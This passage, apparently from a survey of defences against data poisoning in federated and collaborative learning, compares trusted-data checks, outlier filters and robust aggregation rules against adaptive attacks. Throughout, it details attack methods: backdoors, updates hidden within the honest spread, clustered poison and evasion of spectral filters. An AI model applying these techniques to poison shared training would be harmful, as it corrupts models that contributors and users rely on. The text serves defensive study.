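The methods above test every contribution. In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) use trusted data only at the end, to choose between finished answers. They call this semi-verified learning. The learner has a large data set of which only a share α is real, and the rest may be anything. It also has a few examples verified to come from the real population.

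The curator needs the verified examples when α, the fraction of records that are real, is one half or less, because the records alone may not be enough to tell which ones are real. For example, if ten contributors send 0 and ten send 1, no rule can choose between the two groups. When half of the records are real, an algorithm can still produce two candidate answers, and the curator can use a few verified examples to identify the right one.

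The same idea works when a smaller share of the records is real. Fake records that resemble the real ones can shift the answer only a little, while those that differ a lot form separate clusters, each producing another candidate answer. If a tenth of the records are real, a list of around ten candidates may be enough. Charikar and colleagues expect the number of verified examples needed to grow only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so choosing among 16 takes about twice as many as choosing among four. The number needed can be far smaller than the number of parameters, because the verified examples are used only to choose among the candidates.

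The chosen answer can be no better than the best one on the list. When α is at most one half, Charikar and colleagues proved an error limit of roughly σ/√α for estimating an average, where σ measures the spread of the real data. For α = 0.1, this limit is about three times the spread.

Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, showed that a longer list can make the error as small as desired, at least for data that follow a bell curve of known width in every direction. The number of trusted points needed is proportional to

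(log 1/α)² / ε⁴,

where ε is the error allowed, in standard deviations. For α = 0.25 and ε = 0.5, this is about 31, ignoring constant factors, however many dimensions the data have. Estimating a million-dimensional average from trusted points alone would take about four million. But the algorithm also needs an amount of untrusted data that grows exponentially with the length of the list, which is about 2,200 here. That is far more data than anyone could collect, so for now the result matters mainly as evidence of how little trusted data is needed in principle.

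### Weighting whole sources

In *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, Konstantinov and Lampert (2019) use trusted data to decide how much weight to give each source before training the final model. For each source i, they calculate a discrepancy dᵢ, which is the largest gap that any model of the chosen type could have between its average loss on the source's data and its average loss on the trusted data. If one source is a hospital that has swapped its labels, a good model will do well on the trusted data and badly on the hospital's, so the discrepancy is large.

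The curator then chooses weights wᵢ that add up to 1 and minimise

Σ wᵢdᵢ + λ·√(Σ wᵢ²/mᵢ),

where mᵢ is the number of examples from source i. The first term favours sources that resemble the trusted data, and the second favours using many sources, in proportion to their size. A very large λ amounts to merging all the data, while λ = 0 puts all the weight on the source closest to the trusted data. The curator sets λ by testing different values on the trusted data.

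In one experiment, the task was to tell positive from negative reviews of a product, given 100 trusted reviews of it and 100 reviews of each of 956 other products. The weighted method had an error rate of 28.9%, compared with 30.1% for training on the trusted reviews alone and 31.2% for training on all the reviews merged. Three methods based on medians did worse than all of these, with error rates of 32.5% or more. In a second experiment, on animal photographs, the researchers corrupted up to all 59 sources. When every source was corrupt, the weighted method did about as well as training on the trusted photographs alone, which is the best possible result in that case.

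The method can work without moving private data, since each source can calculate its own discrepancy. But a dishonest source could falsely report a small one. Konstantinov and Lampert suggest using secure hardware to guarantee the calculation, a requirement many groups of contributors may be unable to meet.

### When the trusted data are unrepresentative

A curator can choose trusted data in good faith and still get an unrepresentative sample. Cao and colleagues note that anyone working on digit recognition could pay people to label some digits, and that Google asked employees to type on its keyboard to create trusted data for word prediction. Those employees may not type like most of the keyboard's users.

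The researchers tested how much this matters by varying the share of FLTrust's 100 trusted images that came from a single class. With ten classes, a representative share is 10%, and guessing gives an error rate of 90%. The table gives error rates in per cent without an attack and under the most damaging attack.

| Share from one class | Digits: none / worst | Clothing: none / worst | Colour photographs: none / worst |
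|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 / 6 | 11 / 14 | 18 / 20 |
| 40% | 6 / 8 | 12 / 16 | 18 / 27 |
| 60% | 8 / 13 | 15 / 90 | 21 / 68 |
| 80% | 11 / 90 | 16 / 90 | 90 / 90 |
| 100% | 80 / 90 | 90 / 90 | 90 / 90 |

FLTrust tolerated a moderate bias in the trusted data well. A larger bias is more worrying because it can stay hidden until somebody attacks. When 60% of the trusted clothing images came from one class, the error rate without an attack was only four points higher than with a representative sample, but an attack made the model useless. Good accuracy without an attack is therefore weak evidence that the trusted data are good enough.

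Trusted data can also go out of date. Fang and colleagues warn that their checks slow a model's adaptation to new data, because the server may misclassify new data as poisoned. If a new form of pneumonia appeared, the first hospitals to see it would send updates that would not improve the model's accuracy on last year's X-rays and might reduce it.

### Backdoors leave validation accuracy unchanged

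Trusted data normally contain no triggers, so they give little warning of a backdoor. In two of Cao and colleagues' tests, a curator who looked only at validation error would have preferred the backdoored model. With plain averaging on digits, the backdoor worked on every image with the trigger, and the error rate on ordinary images was 2%, compared with 4% without the attack. With the trimmed mean on colour photographs, the trigger worked 96% of the time, and the ordinary error rate fell from 24% to 22%.

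FLTrust kept the trigger's success rate to 3% or less on all six data sets. But the attackers had multiplied their updates by the number of contributors, and FLTrust's rescaling cancels that multiplication. A patient attacker could instead send updates of normal length that mostly agree with the server's but each contain a small backdoor component.

Weighting whole sources can miss attacks in a similar way. If a hospital adds a trigger to 2% of its images and changes nothing else, no model's error rate on that hospital's data can change by more than two points. With 100 trusted images and an error rate of 10%, the standard error is three points, so the curator could not tell such a hospital from an honest one. Trusted images that contained the trigger would expose the attack, but the curator would have to know the trigger to make them.

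## Can outlier detection do without a ground truth?

Trusted data cost money to collect, go out of date and rarely contain a backdoor's trigger. Outlier-based defences avoid using them by comparing contributions with one another and removing the unusual ones. Although this requires no labelled examples, someone still has to decide what counts as unusual.

### Removing contributions or limiting their influence

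Centred clipping keeps every contribution but limits how much each can shift the aggregate, whereas a filter deletes the suspicious ones. Deleting an attacker's vector ends its influence completely, but a filter's mistakes are also larger, because it gives no weight to an honest contributor it removes and full weight to an attacker it misses.

The trimmed mean and MultiKrum belong to both groups. The trimmed mean deletes values separately in each coordinate, so most contributors keep some influence, while MultiKrum drops whole vectors. Both rules delete a fixed number of values or vectors every round, even if nobody attacks. Other filters decide how many contributions to remove based on the data, and may remove none. Some also flag suspicious contributors, so that the curator can exclude them from later rounds or ask about their data.

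### Sorting contributors into clusters

An early filter for neural networks was Auror, which Shen, Tople and Saxena presented in *AUROR* (2016). It works in four steps:

1. For each parameter, the server divides the contributors' gradient values into two clusters, using values from the first ten passes through the data.
2. If the centres of the two clusters are further apart than a threshold α, the server marks the parameter as "indicative".
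3. For each indicative parameter, it treats the smaller cluster as suspicious.
4. It removes every contributor who falls in the suspicious cluster for more than half of the indicative parameters, then trains the model again without them.

In the 2016 tests, 30 contributors each held 2,000 handwritten digits. Attackers filled their data with images of one digit labelled as another. With nine attackers and no defence, the model gave the attackers' chosen answer for 96% of the targeted images on average. Auror identified every attacker and cut this rate to below 5%, but it also lowered overall accuracy by three points. When the attackers relabelled 7 as 8, the server found 64 indicative parameters, all in the network's last layer. Two honest contributors were placed in the suspicious cluster, but only for three of the 64 parameters.

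Attackers could evade Auror by poisoning less of their data. When six attackers relabelled 5 as 3 in only 14% of their examples, Auror caught none of them, and the attack succeeded 34% of the time. Shen and colleagues consider that rate too low to achieve an attacker's goal, but a curator might not accept a model that misreads a third of all 5s.

Auror uses no trusted labels, but it needs a majority of honest contributors and a suitable α. Shen and colleagues used 0.02 for the digits and 0.0045 for traffic signs, and they note that the right value depends on the distribution of the training data, which the server never sees. Someone still has to supply α, which is in effect an estimate of how much honest contributors normally differ.

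### When similarity is the warning sign

Auror fails if one attacker enrols under enough false names to form the larger cluster. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) presents FoolsGold, which was designed for this case. FoolsGold treats similarity between updates as suspicious, instead of difference, because false contributors who share one aim should send updates that point the same way, while honest contributors' updates should vary in direction with their data.

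The server adds up each contributor's updates over all the rounds so far and calculates the cosine of the angle between every pair of totals. An honest contributor may happen to resemble an attacker, so the server applies a "pardon" before setting weights. If contributor i's highest cosine with anyone else is lower than contributor j's, the server multiplies the cosine between them by i's highest cosine divided by j's when working out i's weight. Each contributor's provisional weight is 1 minus its highest cosine after this adjustment. The server then rescales the weights so that the largest is 1 and passes each weight w through the formula ln(w/(1 − w)) + 0.5, cutting off the result at 0 and 1.

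Suppose two false contributors have a cosine similarity of 0.98 with each other. Honest contributor A has a similarity of 0.6 with both of them, and honest contributor B has a similarity of 0 with everyone else.

| Contributor | Highest cosine | After the pardon | Provisional weight | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False (both) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Honest A | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 1 |
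| Honest B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Without the pardon, A's provisional weight would have been 0.4 and its final weight only about 0.09.

In the tests from 2018, ten honest contributors each held examples of a single digit. Two false contributors that labelled 1s as 7s were enough to make an undefended model read 96.2% of 1s as 7s, because only one honest contributor held any 1s. MultiKrum did badly in this setting because the honest updates were far apart and the false ones close together, so it removed honest contributors. FoolsGold withstood 990 false contributors against the ten honest ones. It also kept the attack's success below 1% against five false contributors when every honest contributor held a random sample of all the classes, because random variation between batches still made the honest updates differ more than the false ones did.

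FoolsGold is weakest against a single attacker, because that attacker's updates resemble nobody else's. Fung and colleagues suggest combining it with MultiKrum set to f = 1, and in their test the combination stopped a lone attacker and a group of five at the same time. FoolsGold also requires each class to be represented in at least one honest contributor's data. An attacker able to copy that contributor's updates, as in the mimic attack, could cause FoolsGold to mistake the contributor for a false identity and reduce its weight to zero.

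Attackers who know the method can disguise their similarity. One false contributor adds random noise to its update and a second subtracts the same noise, so the two updates look different but their sum is unchanged. This disguise worked when the server compared all the parameters and failed when it compared only the most influential tenth or fewer. False contributors can also calculate their own cosine similarities and send poison only when these are low. To keep them below 0.01, an attacker needed at least ten false names for each honest contributor who held the targeted class. This requirement makes the attack harder, but false names may be easy to create.

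### Consistency over time

*FLDetector* (2022) compares each contributor's updates with its earlier ones and needs no validation data. The server predicts a contributor's next update from its last one, the change in the model since then and an estimate of the loss function's curvature. It measures the gap between the predicted and actual updates over several rounds, then clusters the contributors by the size of their gaps. If they form two distinct groups, the server flags the group with the larger gaps.

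In the hospital example with the loss ½(x − a)², the gradient is x − a. If the model moves from x = 2.0 to x = 1.8, an honest hospital's gradient must fall by 0.2, whatever its value of a. An attacker who makes up a new vector every round will usually break this pattern. But a hospital that falsifies its records once and then computes its gradients faithfully has only changed its a, so its gradient also falls by 0.2. The check cannot detect it in this example.

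Real contributors' loss functions also differ in curvature, which makes honest updates harder to predict. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) found that FLDetector often could not accurately identify malicious contributors, and attributes this to differences in the contributors' data. The paper proposes FLForensics, which takes an input that the deployed model has misclassified and traces the error back to the contributors responsible. Its detection accuracy was perfect or nearly perfect in every experiment. But the method still needs some ground truth, because somebody must first know that the model's answer was wrong.

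### The direction of greatest variance

A poisoned vector can do harm in a large model without being unusually far from the others, as the attack that Bulyan guards against shows. Suppose a model has 10,000 parameters and honest gradients have a standard deviation of 1 in each, so that a typical gradient is 100 away from their average. If 1% of the contributors are attackers, they can all send vectors that are 100 away in the same direction. None of these vectors is unusually distant, but together they shift the average by one standard deviation.

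They also leave a clear trace, raising the variance along their shared direction from 1 to about 100. In general, a share ε of vectors at distance t in one direction shifts the average by εt and adds about εt² to the variance in that direction. The shift is therefore about √ε times the square root of the added variance. If the server can keep the variance in every direction close to an expected level σ², attackers can shift the average by only about σ√ε, however many parameters the model has.

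Spectral filtering uses this relationship. The server finds the direction in which the contributions vary most. If the variance there is too high, the server removes points that lie far out in that direction, then repeats. In 2016, Ilias Diakonikolas and colleagues, and independently Lai, Rao and Vempala, published the first efficient robust methods for estimating averages in many dimensions. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) applied a filter of this kind to model training.

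Here is one filtering step with ten contributors and two parameters. Eight contributors are honest, with two of those eight sending each of (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The honest contributions average (0, 0) and have variance 1 in every direction. The other two contributors are attackers who each send (3, 3), which moves the overall average to (0.6, 0.6).

The contributions vary most along the diagonal from (−1, −1) to (3, 3), where the variance is 3.68, compared with 0.8 at right angles to it. Suppose the curator expects honest contributions to have a variance of about 1 and has set the filter to act when the variance exceeds 2. The server scores each contribution by its squared distance from the average, measured along the diagonal. It then draws a random threshold between zero and the highest score and removes every contribution that scores at or above it.

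| Contribution | Number sent | Score | Chance of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3), poisoned | 2 | 11.52 | 100% |
| (−1, −1) | 2 | 5.12 | 44% |
| (1, −1) or (−1, 1) | 4 | 0.72 | 6% |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0.32 | 3% |

If the threshold is 6, the filter removes only the attackers' vectors. The other eight have a variance of 1 in every direction, so the filter stops and returns their average, (0, 0). If the threshold is 4, the filter also removes the two honest vectors at (−1, −1), and the average becomes (0.33, 0.33), which is still better than (0.6, 0.6).

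The random threshold makes a vector's chance of removal proportional to its score. The two poisoned vectors account for 63% of the total score, so the step removes 2 poisoned vectors and about 1.2 honest ones on average. When the variance is well above what honest vectors can produce, poisoned vectors must cause most of it, so the filter tends to remove more poisoned vectors than honest ones.

The result depends on the limit the curator chose for the filter. With a limit of 4 instead of 2, the filter would have removed nothing. With the limit of 2, it would have removed the two vectors at (3, 3) even if they had come from children's hospitals.

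Sever applies this procedure to individual training examples. It trains a model on all the data, computes the gradient of the loss for each example at the trained parameters, and runs the filter on those gradients. If the filter removes any examples, Sever retrains on the rest and repeats the process until the filter removes none. It works with any ordinary training method, so it is easy to add to an existing system.

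Sever's guarantee applies to data sets in which at least a fraction 1 − ε of the examples are good. For all possible parameters, the good examples' gradients must have a variance of at most σ² in every direction, and their average must be within σ√ε of the true gradient. Sever then has at least a 90% chance of finding parameters at which the size of the true gradient is at most a constant times σ√ε, plus the training method's own error. The number of parameters does not appear in this bound, but models with more parameters need more examples to meet the conditions.

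Diakonikolas and colleagues tested a spam classifier trained on Enron emails. Without poison, it misclassified 3% of test emails. When 1% of the training data was poisoned, the error rate was 7.4% with the outlier filter Sever and between 13.4% and 20.5% with other outlier filters. Sever prevented most of the damage, but the error rate still more than doubled. These were small models from 2018, and researchers have since attacked high-dimensional filters in deep learning.

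### Filters that learn from poisoned data

A filter needs an estimate of where normal data lie, and attackers can influence that estimate if it is calculated from the data being filtered. Suppose 100 clean values average 0 and a filter removes anything more than 3 from the average. If the curator fixed the average at 0 in advance, the filter would remove any poisoned value above 3. If the filter calculates the average from everything it receives, an attacker can add 30 values of 3.9. These raise the average to 0.9, which is exactly 3 below them, so they pass. With only three such values, the attacker could go no higher than about 3.09.

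Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, measured how much this matters. They trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, using 13,007 clean images, and let an attacker add up to 30% as many poisoned ones. They combined two filters, one that removed images too far from the average image of their class and one that removed images too far out along the line between the two class averages.

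In the first version, the filters knew the true class averages. The researchers searched for the worst attack by repeatedly finding the permitted image on which the current model did worst, adding it to the poison and adjusting the model. This search yields both an attack and a limit on the error rate that any attack could cause. The limit was 7%, and the worst attack they found reached 4%. The limit is approximate because it assumes that the model does about as well on new images as on clean training images, and that the filters do not discard clean images that matter.

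In the second version, the filters calculated the class averages from the poisoned data. The classifier was still safe when the poison amounted to 5% or less of the clean data. At 30%, an attack raised the error rate from 1% to 40%. The poisoned images had moved the class averages, which rotated the line between them and let through images far outside the original limits.

The gap between 7% and 40% shows how much knowing the true averages helped in this task. If anything, the gap understates the benefit, because 7% is a limit on all attacks, while 40% is only the worst attack found. But the version with the true averages was a thought experiment, since no curator knows them. A curator could estimate them from trusted images, which would turn the outlier filter into a check against ground truth.

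Outlier filters can fail even when they use the true averages. With such filters in place on a set of film reviews, Steinhardt and colleagues raised the error rate from 12% to 23% using 3% poisoned data. The reviews contained 89,527 distinct words, most of them irrelevant to whether a review was positive, so the attacker had many ways to write harmful reviews that stayed within the filters' limits.

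In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) attacked five common filters that learned from the poisoned data. Each filter discarded the most unusual 5% of each class, and the attacker could add only 3%. The attacks raised the error rate from 3% to 24% on Enron spam detection and from 12% to 29% on film reviews. Earlier attacks, designed without filters in mind, had failed against the same defences.

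Three of the filters failed because the attackers placed their points close together:

- The nearest-neighbour filter removes points that are far from their fifth-nearest neighbour. Six poisoned points in the same place are all at distance zero from five others.
- The loss filter removes points that the model fits badly. A single strange point may not be worth fitting, but a tight group of them is, so the model learns to fit the poison.
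- The subspace filter assumes that clean data vary mainly in a few directions and removes points that stick out in others. A large enough group of identical points makes its own direction one of the few.

An attacker loses little by concentrating the poison in a few distinct points. Koh and colleagues proved that, for two-class linear models and a fixed filter with a convex permitted region, copies of two distinct points can achieve anything that a larger variety could. A curator could delete exact duplicates, but the attacker can add a little noise to each copy. Searching for dense clusters might work better, although ordinary spam also forms clusters because it arrives in batches of nearly identical messages.

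The other two filters used class averages, which 3% of the data cannot move far. The attackers therefore treated the region these filters allowed as fixed and searched inside it for the most harmful points.

These attackers knew the clean training data, the test data and the defence, which is more than most real attackers would know. When the curator used a different training method or loss function from the one the attackers expected, the loss filter became much more effective, but the other four did not. The results are for linear models, and Koh and colleagues leave open whether the attacks would work on neural networks.

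### An assumption in place of labels

Outlier detection can do without trusted labels, but only by assuming what normal data look like. Auror and FoolsGold make nearly opposite assumptions. If twelve contributors send almost identical updates, Auror treats them as the honest majority, while FoolsGold treats them as one attacker using twelve names. Similarly, the subspace filter treats the directions in which the data vary most as normal, while Sever checks those directions for poison. The contributions alone do not show which assumption is right.

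Defenders of filters with proofs can reply that the assumption behind those filters is at least explicit. Sever's theorem assumes a limit σ² on the variance of good gradients, and a looser limit weakens the guarantee, since doubling σ doubles the error allowed. A curator can compare that limit with experience from earlier projects more easily than a vague idea of what looks suspicious. Koh and colleagues call provable security under a well-defined threat model the "gold standard" and encourage more work on it.

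I find nothing in the reply to dispute as far as it goes, but it leaves the curator with a practical problem.

The limit σ applies only to the variance of the good gradients, which the curator cannot measure without first knowing which gradients are good. Setting σ too low removes honest contributors, and setting it too high lets more poisoned gradients through. Koh and colleagues doubt that more sophisticated models of normal data would stop poisoning, because even a perfect model must accept rare but plausible points, and an attacker can send many of them.

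Several newer detectors use a reference again. *Using Anomaly Detection to Detect Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications* (Raza, Li and colleagues, 2022) builds a reference model from a public data set to help recognise malicious updates from models trained on heart recordings and on data about people's movements. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) reports that existing detectors often misclassify honest contributors as malicious, especially when different kinds of attack occur together. Its method, SafeFL, generates a data set during training and uses it to distinguish honest contributors from malicious ones.

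*EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reviews why clustering defences fail. Methods that always divide updates into two clusters discard honest updates in rounds without an attack, and they keep the wrong cluster when attackers are the majority. Methods that look for dense regions don't need a fixed number of clusters, but they can split honest updates into many small groups or mistake a tight group of attackers for the honest one.

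EnCAgg also looks for dense regions, but first it reduces every update to its position along the two directions of greatest variance. The server uses the distance between two contributors it knows to be honest as a guide to how close neighbours should be, and identifies the honest cluster from the known honest contributors. A small generative model then creates artificial points around the edge of that cluster. These points connect the cluster to honest updates just outside it, so a second round of clustering can recover them. The server averages only the real updates in the final cluster.

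In tests on digits, colour photographs and news recommendation, EnCAgg did better than the methods Zhang and colleagues compared it with, at both low and high shares of attackers. It requires the server to know at least two contributors who are certainly honest. Zhang and colleagues write that it needs no trusted data, but these contributors' updates serve the same purpose as the trusted data set in FLTrust. The tests assume that attackers do not know how the server combines the updates, so they provide little evidence of how EnCAgg would perform against an attacker who designs poisoned updates to be close to those of the known honest contributors.

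## Which defences hold up in tests against attackers who adapt?

In 2019, Fang and colleagues let 20 of 100 contributors attack a small neural network trained to recognise handwritten digits. With Krum as the aggregation rule, the error rate was 11% without an attack, 10% when the attackers sent random noise or swapped labels, and 75% when they designed their vectors to exploit Krum.

An attack is adaptive if its designer took the defence into account. Tests with noise or swapped labels are easier to run, but a defence can pass all of them and still fail against an attacker who knows how it works.

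### Room inside the honest spread

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch et al., 2019) presents one of the best-known adaptive attacks. The attacker hides poisoned contributions within the ordinary variation among honest ones.

Suppose 40 honest contributors and ten attackers each send one number. The honest numbers follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and every attacker sends 0.5. About twelve honest numbers are larger than 0.5, so a filter that removes the highest values would remove those before any of the attackers' numbers. The average of all 50 numbers is 0.1. The median is 0.32, about three times as far from the honest average.

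Bulyan can do even worse. It first selects n − 2f = 30 vectors. If these come from all ten attackers and twenty typical honest contributors, about fourteen of the 30 numbers are below 0.5, ten are equal to it and six are above. The median is then 0.5, and Bulyan averages the ten numbers closest to it, which all come from attackers.

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran this attack in *RECESS Vaccine for Federated Learning* with the same numbers of contributors and attackers, on a network that classified colour photographs. Accuracy with Bulyan fell from 66.0% to 9.7%, about the same as random guessing among ten classes. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points with the trimmed mean and by about three with the coordinate-wise median.

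Krum reached 50.6% accuracy in that run, where the attackers could see the honest gradients, but only 31.4% in another run where they could not. It is hard to see why attackers would do more damage with less information, so even fairly large differences between results in this experiment may be due to chance.

### Reversing the direction of the average

Another 2019 attack, by Xie and colleagues (who also designed Zeno), targets the aggregate's direction. Late in training, the average of the honest contributions is small in magnitude, so the small error that a robust rule allows can reverse that direction.

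In the example above, suppose the honest average is −0.1 instead of 0 and the attackers send 0.4. The median becomes about 0.22, which has the wrong sign, so the model moves in the direction that increases the loss. The attack is called inner-product manipulation because it makes the inner product of the aggregate and the honest average negative.

Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023), in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*, tested an attack by Xie and colleagues against spectral filters, which identify the direction of greatest variance. With 20 attackers among 100 contributors, the attack reduced accuracy by less than five percentage points on digits, clothing and colour photographs. Xie and colleagues had designed it to defeat weaker rules such as Krum and the median, so this result supports the filters more than it shows that the attack is weak.

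### Optimising against a known rule

Fang and colleagues treated the attack as an optimisation problem. The attackers estimate which way the honest contributions would move each parameter, then push the aggregate the other way as far as the aggregation rule allows.

Attackers can shift the trimmed mean even if the server trims all their values. If they all send values slightly above the highest honest one, the server removes those values along with an equal number of the lowest honest ones, which raises the average.

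The table gives the error rates of neural networks, in per cent, with and without an attack. Twenty of the 100 contributors were attackers, who knew the aggregation rule but saw only their own data.

| Data | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 11 → 75 | 6 → 14 | 6 → 28 |
| Clothing | 16 → 90 | 10 → 26 | 9 → 21 |
| Images of bowel-cancer tissue | 29 → 73 | 17 → 69 | 17 → 57 |
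| Breast-cancer measurements | 3 → 17 | 2 → 14 | 3 → 17 |

The trimmed mean looks adequate on digits but nearly useless on tissue images, where its error rate was also higher before any attack. It also mattered whether the attacker knew which aggregation rule was in use. On a simpler digit classifier, an attack designed for the trimmed mean left Krum's error rate at 14%, the same as without an attack, while one designed for Krum raised it to 70%.

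Shejwalkar and Houmansadr refined this approach in 2021. Their tailored attack searches for the largest malicious change that a particular aggregation rule will accept. They also designed two versions for attackers who do not know the rule. In the Min-Max attack, no poisoned vector is further from any honest one than the two most distant honest vectors are from each other. The Min-Sum attack uses sums of squared distances instead. A distance-based defence then has no obvious basis for excluding the poisoned vectors while keeping the honest outliers.

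In tests by Yan and colleagues where 20% of participants were attackers, the tailored attack cut the trimmed mean's accuracy on colour photographs from 66.1% to 22.8% and MultiKrum's from 64.9% to 29.2%. On shopping records with 100 classes, Krum's accuracy fell from 62.1% to 0.8%, no better than guessing.

In *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) tailored attacks to several newer defences. They attacked FLAME, which shortens long updates to the median length, groups the updates by direction and keeps the group that contains more than half of the contributors. They also attacked FLDetector, centred clipping and a method that combines contributors' momentum with averaging over the most tightly packed group.

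Yang and colleagues report breaking all four of these defences. Their attacks on centred clipping use vectors short enough that the server never clips them. They used backdoors against the other three, and report that an attack on overall accuracy based on the 2021 work failed completely against those three. Momentum did well in earlier tests, but those tests measured overall accuracy, so its good record may not extend to backdoors.

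### The shortcut in strong filters

Spectral filters are attractive because their error bounds, unlike those of simpler rules, do not grow with the number of parameters. Choudhary and colleagues found a weakness in how people run these filters.

Standard methods of finding the direction of greatest variance take time proportional to the cube of the number of parameters, which for a model with 1.7 million parameters is about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations per step. Earlier researchers therefore split each vector into pieces of 1,000 parameters and filtered each piece separately. An attacker can add an error to each piece just small enough to pass the filter. Errors in different pieces are at right angles to one another, so the total error grows with the square root of the number of pieces. With 1,700 pieces, the total is about 41 times the error in one piece.

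The filter caught none of the poisoned vectors. With 20 attackers among 100 contributors, accuracy fell from 94% to 7% on digits, by 70 points on clothing and by 62 points on colour photographs. When the attackers saw only their own gradients, accuracy fell by 86 points on digits, 65 on clothing and 26 on colour photographs. An attack by 5% of contributors still reduced accuracy on clothing by 74 points.

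Choudhary and colleagues argue that the bottleneck is hard to avoid in general, because a fast filter of this kind would also give a fast way to find the direction of greatest variance for certain inputs. With only 100 contributors, however, the server doesn't need a fast filter. The direction must be a combination of the 100 vectors, so the server can find it from a 100 × 100 table of their inner products. This takes about 17 billion multiplications for the larger model.

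That would close the gaps between the pieces, but it would not restore the original guarantee, because with so few vectors in so many dimensions, noise in the honest vectors alone produces a large variance in some direction. A filter has to tolerate that much variance from attackers too.

### Attackers who do not coordinate

Most of these attacks assume that the attackers work together. In a system with a million phones, a 20% share would mean keeping 200,000 devices in contact every round without being noticed.

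In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) tested an attack in which compromised devices do not communicate with each other. They imagine malware that infects phones and then acts alone on each one. It has access to the phone's own data and the shared models the server has sent, but not to the aggregation rule or anyone else's update. It uses the changes from one shared model to the next to estimate roughly how much variation would look normal.

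In digit recognition with 20% of participants attacking, this attack lowered accuracy by 12.2 points under the median, 12.5 under MultiKrum and 15.2 under the trimmed mean. Four newer defences did far worse. Accuracy fell by 79.2 points under FLAME and by about 80 under SignGuard, FreqFed and clipped clustering, nearly as much as under plain averaging. It fell by 7.4 points under FLTrust, which compares updates with one computed from trusted data.

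Working alone weakened the attack surprisingly little. In the same experiment, the median lost 14.3 points and the trimmed mean lost 21.3 under the coordinated attack by Fang and colleagues, in which the attackers also had the advantage of knowing the aggregation rule.

Some of the figures that Mouri and colleagues report for older attacks are identical to two decimal places in two separate experiments, which looks like a copying error. The results on digits do not have this problem.

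### A backdoor aimed at Krum's choice

Krum outputs a single submitted update, so an attacker whose update it selects controls the whole step. *Bypassing Krum* (Subramanian, Khan and Islam, 2026) presents a backdoor attack that exploits this. The attackers know that the server uses Krum but cannot see honest updates. They train clean models on their own data to estimate where honest updates are densest, and place the poisoned update there because Krum selects from the densest region.

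The network in the test classified colour photographs. In each round, three of the ten contributors were malicious, which is within the limit set by n > 2f + 2.

| Rule | Backdoor works: crude attack | Backdoor works: attack aimed at Krum | Ordinary accuracy under the aimed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.5% | 95.6% | 94.4% |
| Krum | 7.9% | 100% | 91.8% |
| MultiKrum | 5.4% | 99.7% | 93.1% |

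Krum and MultiKrum worked well against the crude backdoor attack, which multiplies the poisoned update, but they were no better than plain averaging against the attack aimed at Krum. Testing only the crude attack would therefore overstate how well they defend against backdoors. These results do not contradict Krum's proof, which does not rule out a backdoor close to the honest gradient.

### Repairing old rules

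*Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* (Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues, 2025) argues that new rules are unnecessary, despite the many earlier failures. Minghong Fang, who also led the 2019 attack paper, and colleagues kept the trimmed mean and the median but changed their inputs.

Their method, FoundationFL, has three steps:

1. For each parameter, the server notes the highest and lowest values it has received, which gives it two extreme vectors.
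2. It finds the contribution that is furthest from the nearer of these extremes, and makes copies of it, usually half as many as there are contributors.
3. It applies the trimmed mean or the median to the contributions and the copies together.

The copies that FoundationFL adds make the set of contributions more uniform, which leaves less room for attacks that hide within the spread of honest ones. With 20 attackers among 100 contributors, the 2019 attack raised the trimmed mean's error rate on digits from 6% to 27% and the median's from 5% to 23%. With FoundationFL, both error rates stayed at 5%. They also stayed at 5% in a test with 1,000 contributors, of whom the server picked 30% each round, while the ordinary median's error rate reached 38%.

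But the seven attacks in the main tests all predate FoundationFL, and the method gives attackers an obvious target because the server might copy a poisoned vector. The researchers' own figures show that this can happen, since one of the attacks raised the error rate to 91% when they trained the model on the selected update alone.

With 100 contributors and 50 copies of the selected vector, if an attacker's vector were selected, 20 attackers would supply 70 of the 150 vectors, just short of half. Thirty attackers would supply 80, a majority. FoundationFL's error rate on digits was no higher than 12% even with 45 attackers, so the selected vector presumably came from an honest contributor most of the time in those tests. An attack designed to get a malicious vector selected would be a better test.

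Fang and colleagues assume that attackers cannot see the copies because the server is secure. They also assume that attackers can see every contribution and know the aggregation rule. The server chooses the vector to copy by a fixed formula, so an attacker with this knowledge could work out which vector it copies.

### The three kinds of defence on the same tests

Two of these studies test a robust aggregation rule, a validation-based defence and an outlier-based defence in the same experiments. In the table, the trimmed mean represents the robust rules and FLTrust represents the validation-based defences. The outlier-based defence is FLAME in the tests by Mouri and colleagues and DnC in those by Yan and colleagues. DnC is a spectral filter that examines a random sample of the parameters, and Shejwalkar and Houmansadr proposed it along with their attacks.

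All the tests had 20% attackers. The numbers are points of accuracy lost to the attack. The last column instead shows how many points less accurate than plain averaging the three defences are when nobody attacks, in the same order.

| Attack | Setting | Trimmed mean | FLTrust | Outlier filter | Cost without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Little Is Enough | Colour photographs, Yan and colleagues | 1.7 | 1.5 | DnC: 3.6 | 0 / 2.6 / 2.0 |
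| Tailored | Digits, Yan and colleagues | 11.0 | 6.5 | DnC: 2.3 | 0 / 0.4 / 0.2 |
| Tailored | Colour photographs, Yan and colleagues | 43.3 | 17.1 | DnC: 18.0 | 0 / 2.6 / 2.0 |
| Tailored | Characters by many writers, Yan and colleagues | 20.9 | 6.2 | DnC: 45.4 | 0.2 / 0 / 0.3 |
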